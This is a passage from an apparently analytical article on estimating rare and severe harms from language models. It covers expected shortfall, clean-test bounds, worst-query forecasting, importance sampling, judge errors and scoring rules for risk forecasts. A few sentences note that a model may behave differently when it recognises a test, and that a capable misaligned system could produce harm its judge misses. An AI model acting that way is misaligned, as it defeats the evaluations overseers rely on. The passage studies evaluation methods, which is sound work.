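| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.689 | 1.31–2.00 | 10.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.782 | 3.30–4.25 | 8.4 |
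| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.499 | 3.15–3.83 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.560 | 3.868 | 3.48–4.27 | 6.9 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.589 | 3.895 | 3.34–4.67 | 6.6 |
| GPT-4o | 0.748 | 4.519 | 4.07–4.94 | 6.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.209 | 5.286 | 4.95–5.61 | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1.296 | 5.735 | 5.11–6.49 | 4.4 |
| Mistral Large | 1.322 | 5.988 | 5.28–6.88 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.968 | 7.934 | 6.65–9.33 | 4.0 |
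| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.397 | 6.89–10.17 | 3.9 |

Ranking by ES gives the same order except that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro swap places. This swap may be noise, because their ES values differ by 0.28 and, if the two estimates were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −0.30 to 0.87. Using the same prompts for both models could narrow the interval, but it made almost no difference for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose reported interval is −0.73 to 0.54.

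Abhishek and colleagues propose admitting only models whose ES is below a chosen limit. With these data, a limit on the mean could nearly always admit the same models. For example, an ES limit of 4 admits the first five models in the table, and so does a limit of 0.6 on the mean. Only an ES limit between 3.499 and 3.782 could lack an equivalent limit on the mean.

The table doesn't support the abstract's claim that models with similar average risk can show "more than twofold differences in tail exposure". ES differs by more than a factor of two in 18 of the 55 pairs of models, but in each of those pairs the means differ by a factor of at least 2.8. In the six pairs whose means are within 10% of each other, ES differs by at most 13%. One of the paper's examples compares Claude Sonnet 4.5 with DeepSeek Chat and Mistral Large, which have more than three times its ES but also more than eight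 times its mean.

gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek Chat rank seventh and eighth by both the mean and ES, although an appendix presents them as a case in which the choice of measure reverses a decision. DeepSeek Chat's mean is 7% higher and its ES 8% higher, and the interval for the difference in ES includes zero.

Summarising harm by its tail does change the apparent size of the differences between models. From the safest model to the riskiest, the mean rises by a factor of almost 14 but ES only by a factor of 5. Abhishek and colleagues write that the models are further apart under ES, which is true of the differences in log-risk but not of the ratios. The ratios shrink because the safest model's harm is concentrated in fewer prompts. The worst 5% of prompts supply 54% of the total log-risk for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safest model, but only 19% for Llama 3.1 405B, the riskiest.

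Other choices in the evaluation affect the order at least as much as the choice between mean and ES. Moving the ES level from 95% to 90% or 97.5% also reverses one pair. Leaving out either the Claude or the Gemini judge reverses three, while leaving out GPT-5.1 reverses none. This matters because Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were also among the models being ranked. The benchmark and scoring method can matter far more. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) ranks 13 other models by their rate of unsafe answers under several evaluation conditions. The safest model stayed among the three with the lowest rates, but a mid-ranked model moved across nine positions.

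### Which kind of harm looks worst

The mean and ES differ more on what developers should fix first. Epistemic reliability has the worst mean score of the four dimensions for all eleven models, but bias has the worst ES for nine of them. GPT-4o, for instance, has mean scores of 0.161 for epistemic reliability and 0.126 for bias, but ES values of 0.722 and 0.752. Factual weaknesses are spread over many answers, whereas serious bias is concentrated in fewer. A developer who ranked the dimensions by ES rather than the mean would therefore usually start with bias instead of epistemic reliability.

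These figures treat each dimension's worst prompts separately. Abhishek and colleagues also looked at the prompts with the highest total log-risk. On those prompts, bias contributes most for eight models and epistemic reliability for the other three (Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o), even though bias has the worst tail for GPT-4o when each dimension is measured separately.

The scoring formulas may explain part of this pattern. The bias score can rise by up to 50% if the bias is explicit or affects people who belong to several disadvantaged groups, and the epistemic score has no such multiplier. Abhishek and colleagues warn against reading the scores as evidence of how serious the different kinds of harm are.

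### Three layers of caution

SHARP gives extra weight to severe results three times: when it combines the judges' scores, when it takes logarithms, and when it averages the worst 5% of prompts. The first two steps interact. In the earlier example, where one judge gives 1 and the others give 0, the log-risk would be 0.41 with a plain average of the judges. With the entropic measure it is 1.53, nearly four times as high, before ES is applied.

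So the "mean" in the table is an expected severity on a convex scale, the kind of aggregate discussed in the previous section, rather than a plain average of the judges' scores. It already responds strongly to severe answers, which may be one reason it agrees so well with ES.

Without the logarithm, however, ES barely distinguishes most of the models. Abhishek and colleagues also combine the four scores into an "any-harm probability" between 0 and 1. Its ES is at least 0.96 for ten of the eleven models, because their worst answers all score close to the maximum. The logarithm spreads these answers out, but how far depends on an arbitrary constant, the 0.000001 in the formula, which limits the log-risk from one dimension to 13.8. A single prompt that reaches this limit adds about 0.31 to a model's ES, more than the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

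Abhishek and colleagues say that only the order of the scores is meaningful and that they are not calibrated probabilities of real harm. This is a problem for both the mean and ES because they average the scores, so a different scale could change how the models rank even if it kept every answer in the same order. VaR would be safer because the same answer stays at the 95th percentile on any increasing scale, but it would still not reflect how bad the answers beyond that percentile are.

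The results also depend on the prompts, which deliberately probe sensitive subjects. None of the models has an ES close to 20 times its mean, the ratio that holds when at most 5% of answers cause harm. In ordinary traffic, where harm is much rarer, the 95% ES per answer would probably be 20 times the mean, so it would rank the models exactly as the mean does. A model can also score low by refusing to answer, which SHARP doesn't distinguish from a safe and useful reply.

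SHARP's tail also covers only variation between prompts. Because it uses one answer per prompt, it doesn't show how badly the same prompt could go on another try. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that a model that seems safe can have rare harmful answers that would still occur at the scale of deployment. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), which trains one model to work at different ES levels, suggests a way to include variation between answers to the same prompt, by having people score several answers to each prompt and averaging the worst scores. It also notes that there is no generally accepted procedure for choosing the ES level.

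### Inequality measures for recorded incidents

Records of past incidents offer another way to study severity. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analysed 1,498 incidents from the MIT AI Incident Tracker. Each incident has ratings from 0 to 5 for ten categories of harm, such as physical, financial and environmental, with separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm. Giudici and colleagues wanted to compare the categories without assuming that the steps between ratings are equal.

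Their first measure is the area under a curve that plots the rank of each rating against the share of incidents at or below it. For direct harm, malicious content has the highest value, 0.3588, and environmental harm the lowest, 0.2499. But if straight lines connect the points of the curve, the area is exactly

(mean rating + 0.5)/6.

The measure therefore treats the steps between ratings as equal, which it was meant to avoid, and ranks categories by their mean rating. The environmental value of 0.2499 corresponds to a mean rating of almost exactly 1, which is consistent with nearly every environmental incident being rated 1.

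Their second approach uses Gini indices, which economists use to measure income inequality. For each category, they count the incidents at each rating from 1 to 5, taking direct, indirect and inferred harm together, and measure how unequal the five counts are. This reverses the order of the categories, except that financial harm and differential treatment keep their relative order. Environmental harm now comes first at 0.4612 and malicious content last at 0.3592.

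This happens because the index measures concentration at any rating, low or high. If every incident were rated 1, the counts would be as unequal as possible and the index would be 0.4619, almost exactly the environmental value. It would also be 0.4619 if every incident were rated 5. Moving incidents from rating 1 to rating 5 would first lower the index and then raise it, so it isn't monotone and can't serve as a risk measure in the sense used here. Giudici and colleagues caution that a higher value does not by itself mean greater severity, but they still suggest that the categories with the highest values may deserve a closer look when people set priorities. Here, that would direct attention to the category with the least recorded harm.

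The incident data contain a tail, but few incidents fall in it. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents are rated 1 and only 10 are rated 5. To use those ten in an ES or an expected severity, an evaluator would have to decide how many incidents rated 1 are as bad as one rated 5, and the ratings don't contain that information.

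## Can the tail be estimated from the samples an evaluation can afford?

A test of a few thousand answers can estimate the tail of harms that occur at least once in every few hundred answers. For rarer harms, evaluators have to extrapolate or make the harms artificially common, and both methods rest on assumptions that the same test can't check. Expected shortfall (ES) at 95% is often little harder to estimate than the mean, because the main difficulty for both is that the harm is rare.

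### What a clean test rules out

Abhishek and colleagues used 901 prompts, so the worst 5% is about 45 prompts. That is a reasonable number to average if most of them produce some harm, but in ordinary traffic all 45 may be harmless.

Suppose evaluators test n independent answers and find no harm, so the sample estimate of ES is zero. If the true harm rate is q, the chance of finding none is (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once q exceeds about 3/n. So 3/n is a 95% upper bound on the harm rate. If no harm is worse than M, the mean is at most 3M/n, and for n of 60 or more, ES at 95% is at most 20 times that, or 60M/n.

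On the first section's severity scale, where M is 10,000, the ES could still be as high as about 670 after a clean test of 901 answers. Lowering that bound to 1, the severity of an insulting reply, would take 600,000 clean answers. By the same rule, *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) reports that certifying a failure rate of one in a billion takes about three billion runs without a failure.

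In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) asks how far a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose the harm rate is either p or half of p. If p is 1 in 100, a clean test of 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench benchmark, reduces the odds of the higher rate by a factor of almost 14. If p is 1 in 1,000, the same result reduces those odds by only about 23%. Even a clean test of 100,000 prompts can't halve the odds unless p is at least about 1 in 72,000.

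A more discriminating test can provide more evidence than a longer one. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a team of attackers would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If the team fails once, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. With p at 1 in 1,000, the same reduction would take about 4,400 clean prompts. But if the team would also break a safe model 85% of the time, its failure divides the odds by only 1.5. A high attack success rate is therefore not enough, and evaluators rarely know how often an attack would succeed against a safe model.

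### When the sample contains some harm

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, give a simple formula for the sampling error of ES. With n independent observations, the standard error is about

(standard deviation of the larger of X and VaRₚ(X)) / ((1 − p)√n).

The proof covers bounded, continuous distributions, but the result also holds for the example deployment in the first section, because a small change in the level doesn't move VaR there. With 901 observations, the standard error is 0.47 for the mean of 2.8 (17%) and 8.4 for the ES of 46 (18%).

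The disaster model causes a harm of 1,000 with probability 0.001. Its ES at 95% is 20 times its mean, so estimates of the two have the same relative error, roughly one divided by the square root of the expected number of harmful answers in the sample. A sample of 901 answers has an expected 0.9 harmful answers, which gives a relative error of about 105%. Reducing the error to 10% takes about 100 harmful answers, or about 100,000 answers in all.

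A stricter level makes ES harder to estimate. The worst 0.1% of 901 answers is less than one answer, so the sample ES at 99.9% is the largest harm observed. For the disaster model, that estimate is 1,000 with probability 59% and 0 otherwise, so the estimates average about 590, although the true value is 1,000.

On average, the expected shortfall (ES) of a sample can understate the true ES but never overstate it, so an evaluator who takes the sample ES at face value will tend to underestimate the tail. This is because ES is concave as a function of the loss distribution, and the loss distributions of the possible samples average out to the true one.

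### Forecasting the worst query

A test without harmful answers still contains information if evaluators measure how close each query came to causing harm. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Erik Jones and colleagues use the harm probability of each query for this purpose. Their forecast has four steps:

- Estimate the harm probability p of every test query.
- Turn it into the score −log(−log p), which rises with p.
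- Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of queries above each score.
- Extend the line to a share of 1/n, which gives the harm probability that one query in n should exceed.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the far tail of a distribution takes one of three standard shapes. The line is approximately straight for one of them, the Gumbel shape.

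Suppose the line gives a harm probability of 0.1% for one query in 100 and 1% for one in 1,000. This tenfold step in rarity multiplies −log p by two thirds, from 6.9 to 4.6. Each further tenfold step does the same, so the forecast is 4.6% for one query in 10,000 and 13% for one in 100,000. Evaluators can thus use a test of 1,000 queries, none with a harm probability above a few per cent, to predict that a large deployment will contain a query that often causes harm.

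Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Their forecasts missed by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A log-normal distribution fitted to all the test queries missed by 2.4, a factor of about 250. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. Low forecasts are a problem because they give developers false confidence.

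The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, even though 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method is usually good but occasionally very inaccurate, and nothing in the test shows which is true of a given forecast.

In most of these experiments, the harm probability was the chance that the model would produce one fixed harmful sentence. This takes little compute to calculate but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers and counted those that contained a key term. The average forecast error there was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. All the forecasts extended at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test and assumed that test and deployment queries came from the same distribution.

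*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines where the forecast goes wrong. Sampling noise tends to push the forecast too high when the line is fitted to ten points, which may help explain why only 34% of the earlier forecasts were too low. If the true curve bends, the forecast can be too high or too low. If the test lacks a rare kind of query that the deployment contains, the forecast tends to be too low. In the example above, suppose one query in 10,000 is of an unusual kind with a 50% probability of harm. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none of these, and the line will then predict a 13% probability of harm for the worst query in 100,000, although about ten of those 100,000 queries have a probability of 50%.

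Schwarzer and Niekum used real user prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. In one case, which they chose because the error was large, it was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low even though the deployment set was only about eight times the size of the test set.

Their remedy is to train the model until its tail follows the line. This reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings and also lowered worst-case risk. But if the training queries also lack the rare kind, there is little reason to expect this training to help.

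### Many answers to one query

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Rico Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. They took one answer per request using greedy decoding, which chooses the most likely word at each step, and then sampled 10,000 answers at random.

| Model | Harmful in the single greedy answer | Harmful at least once in 10,000 samples |
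|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B could reach 74% even if its answers are usually safe, because a request with a harm probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful answer in 10,000 attempts. The experiment still shows that testing a single answer per request hides large differences between models, such as the one between Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4.

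Sampling 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They sample from an altered, less safe version of the model and correct for the alteration by multiplying each harmful answer by

(its probability under the original model) / (its probability under the altered one).

For example, suppose harmful answers have a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the original model and 1 in 10 under the altered one, and each harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely under the altered model. About 50 of 500 samples from the altered model will be harmful, and each counts as 1/1,000 of an answer. The estimated probability of harm under the original model is then 50 × 0.001/500, or 1 in 10,000. With 500 samples from the original model, evaluators would probably have seen no harmful answers.

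In their tests, this matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the model's weights. It can also fail if the altered model rarely produces some type of harmful answer that the original produces, because those answers have enormous weights in the estimate but seldom appear in the sample.

A precise estimate of the harm probability for one wording of a request may be little help in predicting it for another. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the safeguards. The probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. One rewording raised it for Llama 3.1 8B from about 1 in 8 million to 28%.

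They also used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst harm probability among the other 70%, with good results. However, they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every original request had rewordings in both groups. Forecasting the risk from new subjects would be harder.

### Which of these figures describe a tail?

Every figure in these two studies is calculated from the harm probabilities of individual queries. A query's harm probability is the mean of a variable that equals 1 if an answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. The figures differ in how they combine these means across queries.

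| Figure | How it combines harm probabilities |
|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | Takes the largest |
| Behaviour frequency | Gives the share above a threshold |
| Aggregate risk | Depends only on their mean, when queries are drawn independently |
| Queries with a harmful answer in 10,000 samples | Averages 1 − (1 − p)^10,000 |

Aggregate risk is the chance that a rare harm happens at least once across n queries. If the queries are drawn independently, its expected value is 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ, where m is the mean harm probability, so for a given n it depends only on the mean. It is the same whether every query has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm or one query in 10,000 always causes harm and the rest never do. Worst-query risk is 0.0001 in the first case and, in a large deployment, almost certainly 1 in the second. Evaluators may still need to extrapolate the tail to estimate aggregate risk, because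 a few rare queries can account for most of the mean.

Evaluators can calculate the mean harm by multiplying the harm rate by the average severity of a harmful answer. Importance sampling can estimate both factors. These estimates also give ES at 95% when harm is so rare that ES is a fixed multiple of the mean. At stricter levels, evaluators also need the distribution of severities.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) deals with severity more directly. Its method, RARETRAP, estimates the probability that a model's resource use exceeds a high threshold, and it worked on ten open-weight and two frontier models. The results hold for an artificial distribution of prompts, so they don't measure how often models exceed the threshold in real traffic.

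### Mistakes by the judge

At these sample sizes, a language model usually has to decide which answers are harmful. Let r be the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and f the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. If the true harm rate is q, the judge reports

rq + f(1 − q).

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to estimate how often Pinterest users see content that breaks the rules. With a true rate of 0.1%, a false-positive rate f of 0.1% makes about half of all detections false. Missed harm has a smaller effect, since a judge that misses 10% of harmful answers lowers the count of true detections by only a tenth. The bias changes direction as harm becomes more common. In an example from *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), a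 judge with a 30% false-positive rate and a 10% miss rate overstates true rates below 75% and understates those above.

False detections cause the largest errors in the tail. Suppose 0.1% of answers cause a harm of 100, and the judge mistakes another 0.1% for the most serious crime on the scale, with a harm of 10,000. The mean rises from 0.1 to 10.1, and ES at 95% rises from 2 to 202. ES at 99.9% should be 100, but it is almost 10,000 because the judge's mistakes fill nearly the whole tail. Importance sampling doesn't solve this problem, since it estimates how often the judge would flag an answer, including by mistake.

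If r and f are known, evaluators can solve the formula for q. With a reported rate of 0.2%, r = 0.9 and f = 0.1%, the corrected rate is 0.11%. It would be about 0.06% if f were 0.15%, and zero if f were 0.2%. Measuring an f of 0.1% to within about 10% takes roughly 100,000 human-labeled safe answers.

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) corrects the limit instead of the estimate. A limit of 0.1% on the true rate becomes a limit of f + (r − f) × 0.1% on the reported rate. For r = 0.9 and f = 1%, the new limit is 1.09%, while a perfectly safe model would have a reported rate of 1%. Even if evaluators knew r and f exactly, they would need around 50,000 answers for the gap between those two rates to equal two standard errors.

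Human reviewers can remove most false detections much more easily than they can find the harm the judge missed. If the judge flags 200 of 100,000 answers, people can read all 200, but any missed harm is somewhere among the other 99,800. If they read 3,000 of those and find nothing, the rule of 3/n still allows a missed-harm rate of up to 0.1%. A test on known harmful answers can give a better estimate, but only if the judge catches new kinds of harm as reliably as familiar ones, which is doubtful for severe harms. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harm that the judge doesn't recognise.

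Chen and colleagues use human ratings to control ES itself. They sample several answers to each prompt, discard those with a machine score above a cut-off, and record the worst human rating among the rest. They then set the cut-off as high as they can while keeping an upper confidence bound on the ES of those ratings within the limit. If every answer to a prompt is discarded, the model declines to respond.

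The guarantee allows machine and human ratings to disagree in any way, but it relies on large samples. If people find no harm in the calibration data, the estimated ES and its standard error are both zero, so the formula gives an upper bound of zero, which can be far too low when harm is very rare. Chen and colleagues also describe a more cautious bound, from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far a sample distribution can be from the true one. With 901 harmless ratings, this upper bound on ES at 95% is about 0.9M, which is nearly useless, while simple counting gives 0.07M.

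### Queries that the test leaves out

All these bounds assume that deployment queries resemble the test queries. If a share w of deployment traffic is of a kind that the test didn't include, a clean test bounds the overall harm rate only by

(1 − w) × 3/n + w.

More testing reduces the first term and leaves the second unchanged. With 100,000 clean answers and no gap, ES at 95% is at most 0.0006M. If 1% of the traffic is of an untested kind, the bound is 0.2M, more than 300 times as high. The higher bound assumes the worst case, that every untested query causes the maximum harm, and only knowledge about those queries can rule this out.

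Evaluations trade realism against the ability to detect rare harm. OpenAI estimates how common a behaviour is by simulating deployment with realistic prompts, but, according to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, this loses resolution when the behaviour is very rare. Testing with deliberately harmful requests produces more failures, but evaluators must then estimate how often users make such requests. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past use or a small beta test, but add that attackers may adapt to the model and users may find new uses for it. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, and sampling more answers under the same conditions won't reveal that.

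Developers can narrow the problem by limiting where a harm can occur. For ordinary software, *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* proves that most inputs are safe and tests only the rest. Nobody can prove this for a chatbot's free text, but permissions can have a similar effect. Suppose an agent can make payments in only 1% of its sessions. If 1,000 tests drawn from those sessions show no payment harm, the rate of payment harm across all sessions is at most 0.01 × 3/1,000, or 3 in 100,000. Getting the same bound from tests drawn from all sessions would take 100,000 tests with no payment harm. Capping the size of a payment also lowers M, which lowers the bound on ES.

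After release, real traffic is available. Dobi and colleagues sample each day's content with known probabilities, favouring items that look risky, and weight each item in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. The estimate therefore reflects what users saw, while reviewers focus on content that is likely to be harmful. An AI company could sample conversations in the same way, but it would learn about a disaster only after it had begun.

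### Checking a forecast of ES

Suppose two teams forecast the harm from a deployment, and the company later wants to know which team did better. It needs a scoring rule S(x, y) that compares a forecast x with the actual harm y and gives better forecasts lower scores on average. A statistic is elicitable if some scoring rule has its lowest expected score only at the statistic's true value.

Squared error does this for the mean. Brehmer (2017), in *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management*, gives a short proof. If Y has mean t and finite variance, then

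E[(Y − x)²] − E[(Y − t)²] = (x − t)²,

so any forecast other than t has a higher expected score. VaR is also elicitable if the quantile is unique. ES is not, as Tilmann Gneiting showed in 2011.

No scoring rule can work for ES alone. The expected score under a mixture is the weighted average of the expected scores under its parts, so a forecast that is best for both parts must also be best for the mixture. ES doesn't meet this condition. In the earlier pass-or-fail example, two deployments each had an ES of 10 at the 95% level, but their pool had an ES of 14.5.

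Ziegel (2013), in *Coherence and elicitability*, extends the result to all spectral measures except the mean. Among coherent law-invariant measures in general, the only elicitable ones are certain expectiles, a family that includes the mean. The expectile at level τ is the number x for which

τE[(X − x)⁺] = (1 − τ)E[(x − X)⁺],

and for losses it is coherent when τ is at least 1/2. At τ = 1/2 it is the mean. At τ = 0.95, the steady, middle and disaster models score 1, 10 and 18.7, so this measure separates two models that ES at 95% can't tell apart. But it never exceeds 19 times the mean for a non-negative harm, so it can't go on distinguishing ever rarer and larger disasters.

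ES becomes elicitable together with VaR, as Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, prove for distributions with a unique quantile. When ES is positive, one rule from their family, restated for losses, is

log e + [v + (y − v)⁺/(1 − p)]/e,

where v is the forecast of VaR and e the forecast of ES. For any positive e, the expected score is lowest when v is the true VaR. By the formula used earlier for ES as a minimum, the part in square brackets then averages exactly ES. The remaining expression, log e + ES/e, is lowest when e equals ES.

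Despite these results, one can still estimate ES and test whether an estimate is correct. Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, explain that the difficulty lies in ranking forecasts, and that asking for VaR as well removes it. They also warn against relying on tests of correctness alone. In their simulation, such tests accepted a crude model although a better-informed one was available. They suggest that a regulator could require a bank to show that its own model beats a standard one, much as a drug company has to show that a new treatment is superior.

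The obstacle disappears for rare harms. If everyone agrees that harm occurs in fewer than 5% of sessions, VaR at 95% is zero, and the rule above becomes log e + 20y/e, which scores forecasts of ES alone. The rule can do this because ES is then 20 times the mean.

A company may also want to check a forecast continuously instead of waiting for a fixed number of sessions. *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models* (Wang and Yu, 2026) builds on a test that works like a series of bets against the forecast. The bettor starts with 1 and stakes a small fraction of the current capital on each outcome. If the ES forecast is high enough and the VaR is correct, the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the company can stop and reject the forecast as soon as it does. Without a VaR forecast, the test needs other assumptions, such as independent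 losses with a fixed distribution or a particular time-series model for VaR. For rare harms, the test can use a VaR of zero.

How long a betting test takes to detect that a forecast of expected shortfall (ES) is too low depends on how rare the harm is. Suppose the forecast for ES at 95% is 2 because a harm of 100 is expected to occur once in 1,000 sessions. If it occurs ten times as often, a test that stakes 0.1% of its capital per session detects the error after about 500 sessions. A harm of 10,000 expected once in 100,000 sessions gives the same ES. If that harm also occurs ten times as often as forecast, the test takes about 50,000 sessions, even with a stake suited to the rarer harm.
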